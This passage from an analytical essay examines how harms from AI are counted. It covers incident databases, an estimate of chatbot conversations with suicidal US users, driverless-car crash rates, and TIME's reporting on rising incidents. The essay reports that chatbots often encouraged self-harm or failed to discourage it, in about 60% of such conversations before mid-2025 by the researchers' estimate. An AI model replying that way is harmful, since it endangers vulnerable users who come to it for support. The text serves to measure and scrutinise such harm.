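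Some of those 21 entries cover many victims, so the database hasn't necessarily missed all the others. The language model that searched it estimated that between 23 and 970,166 people were harmed. That range is so wide that the entries are almost useless for estimating the number of victims.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that reporting is so incomplete that even a database with some duplicates probably gives a lower limit on most kinds of harm. That is convincing for fraud, but for a single famous event, such as Minab, duplicates make the count too high. A database that counts famous events several times and misses most obscure ones also exaggerates the share of AI's harm that comes from dramatic events.

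### Chatbots and self-harm

To find out whether a harm is growing, Mengesha and colleagues first define exactly who is at risk, from what and over what period. Their main example covers US conversations in which a user seeks support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of these conversations each year the chatbot encourages either or fails to discourage it.

They first searched both databases with the help of a language model. The OECD's monitor limits downloads to 100 results, so they combined several downloads.

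| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, all matches | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database, individual cases | 2 | 6 |
| OECD monitor, all matches | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor, individual cases without duplicates | 1 | 3 |

The other six matches in the AI Incident Database for 2025 were three reports of safety tests and three composite stories, which describe a general pattern instead of a specific case. One composite story was about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Two of the composite stories were enough to raise the model's estimate of harmful conversations in the database from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

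The OECD's monitor had more than six times as many matches for 2025 but half as many individual cases. The researchers reduced its 77 matches to three cases by removing duplicates and composite stories. Chatbots and suicide attracted an unusual number of lawsuits and trend articles that year, so the rest of the monitor would not necessarily shrink as much.

Both databases record mainly deaths, injuries and scandals, whereas the question was about replies. A bad reply that leads to no visible injury almost never makes the news. The researchers therefore estimated the number of bad replies from other data:

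1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. Roughly 18% of them were in the United States.
2. ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main chatbots fell from about 75% to 60%. Adding the other chatbots gives about 34 million weekly American users at the start and 243 million at the end.
3. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to all chatbots gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
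4. OpenAI also published figures on how often its models replied badly in such conversations. The researchers put the share of bad replies at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

The number of incidents in 2025 can be 3, 6, 12, 77 or 4 million, depending on how they are counted. The gap between 3 and 77 comes from duplicates and composite stories. The jump to 4 million comes mostly from counting a bad reply itself as the harm, whether or not anyone was injured.

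### Harm per conversation

The number of harmful conversations rose by about two thirds, but the number of conversations in which such harm could occur, which is the exposure, tripled. Dividing the first by the second gives the rate:

- 2024: 2.4 million ÷ 4 million = 60%
- 2025: 4 million ÷ 12 million = 33%

The 2025 rate is about 0.56 times the 2024 rate, a fall of 44%. Mengesha and colleagues give nearly the same ratio, 0.55, but they print the division as 3/1.7, which is about 1.8 and would mean the rate had risen. They evidently meant 1.7/3.

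The researchers assumed the 60% for 2024 as an input to their calculation, so its appearance in the result doesn't confirm it. The fall in 2025 comes entirely from the lower shares of bad replies after July, when OpenAI changed its models.

The yearly totals also don't show how the number of harmful conversations changed within each year. Under the same assumptions, there would have been about 31,000 a week in January 2024 (34 million users × 0.15% × 60%). The number would have peaked in July 2025 and then dropped sharply, to about 29,000 a week in December (243 million users × 0.15% × 8%). That is slightly fewer than in January 2024, despite seven times as many users, even though the total for 2025 was higher than for 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period.

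That result depends heavily on the assumption that other companies' chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT. If they hadn't improved at all and accounted for 40% of use, the rate for 2025 would be about 44%, still lower than in 2024. But there would have been about 105,000 harmful conversations a week in December, more than three times as many as at the start. The claim that chatbots became safer per conversation is therefore much better supported than any claim that they now do less harm in total.

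The estimate also relies on several other assumptions:

- The 0.15% figure, which OpenAI published once, was right for every week of both years.
- Each user it covers had one such conversation a week. Conversations that lasted longer than a week may count more than once.
- The share of bad replies was already 60% in early 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-4o, the oldest model in its data.
- OpenAI's figures on replies come from conversations it called "challenging", and ordinary conversations went equally badly.
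- A reply that OpenAI considers undesirable is one that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

If ordinary conversations went better, the true number of harmful ones could be far below 4 million. This would affect the fall in the rate less, provided the error was similar in both years. OpenAI supplied the most important figures and is the defendant in most lawsuits over chatbot deaths, so data from another source would be especially useful. Google had released no comparable figures for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot, by May 2026.

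Mengesha and colleagues estimate a probability of about 59% that harm per conversation fell while use rose, and about 10% that both rose. The data don't support a classification in the remaining 32% or so. The calculation treats errors in the exposure and in the number of harmful conversations as unrelated, although they obtained that number by multiplying the exposure. An error in the number of users would affect both and cancel out of the rate, so 59% is probably too low if the figures on replies are sound.

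Driverless cars are easier to study because American companies have to report certain crashes. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which damaged property without injuring anyone. The cars drove an estimated 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes nearly doubled but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 per million miles. The 2025 mileage is the least certain figure, because the researchers had to estimate it from Waymo's public milestones and its approximate share of the industry.

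A crisis line needs the total to decide how many counsellors to hire, while a regulator needs the rate to judge whether safeguards are working.

### TIME's account of rising incidents

Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, an analysis for TIME, reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. By October, 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. Two years of 50% growth multiply the count by 2.25, but the count is a product of three things:

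recorded incidents = use of AI × harm per use × share of harms recorded

If the share of incidents recorded stayed the same over those two years, harm per use more than doubled if use didn't grow, but fell by a quarter if use tripled. Nobody has a figure for the use of every kind of AI, but chatbot use clearly grew much faster than the count of incidents. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 and had 300 million weekly users by January 2025.

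The share of incidents recorded has probably changed too. Atherton told TIME that the rise partly reflects more media scrutiny of AI. The editors' choices also affect the count. Atherton's earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) covers 108 new incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, compared with 148 between May and July. The search through Kosovo's news could account for 15 of the 40 additional incidents.

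The OECD tries to adjust for media attention by dividing the number of incidents and hazards by the number of all AI events in the news. In a conference talk in January, the OECD (2026) described this rate as stable while the number of incidents rose, and it now says on the monitor's website that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news. This is good evidence that some of the growth in the count comes from growth in AI coverage. The rate doesn't measure safety, because the rest of the coverage includes investments, product launches and elections. If AI events in the news doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 while incidents rose from 30 to 45, the share would fall from 3% to 2.25%.

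Booth's figures for particular kinds of harm are more informative than the overall total. Reports of people using AI maliciously, mostly for scams and disinformation, have risen eightfold since 2022. Since 2023, deepfake video has been involved in more incidents than driverless cars, face recognition and content moderation combined. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. General excitement about AI can't explain why some of these rose and others fell, because it should have raised them all.

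Unreliable sorting is one possible explanation for the eightfold rise, since a language model assigned the categories. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested this kind of sorting on ten incidents. Two human experts agreed only modestly about how severe the harms were, scoring 0.31 on a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses. Most of the language models agreed with the experts' final labels for the broad type of risk about as often as the experts had agreed with each other. Ten incidents are too few to settle much, but random mistakes are unlikely to produce a rise that large.

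Journalists could also have moved from one topic to another. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides coverage into 14 themes and finds that some themes' shares rose, some rose and then fell, and others declined. A theme's share can decline because coverage of another theme grew, so a smaller share doesn't mean less harm.

Some evidence about scams doesn't depend on journalists. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. The FBI's 2025 report was the first to include a separate section on AI, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 4,400 complaints that mentioned AI. Still, the harm itself has likely grown, because fraud has increased and deepfakes have become much cheaper.

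Mengesha and colleagues concluded that they couldn't tell whether each attempted scam has become more dangerous. They would need to know how many people received a fraudulent deepfake and ignored it, and neither the scammers nor most of those people report that.
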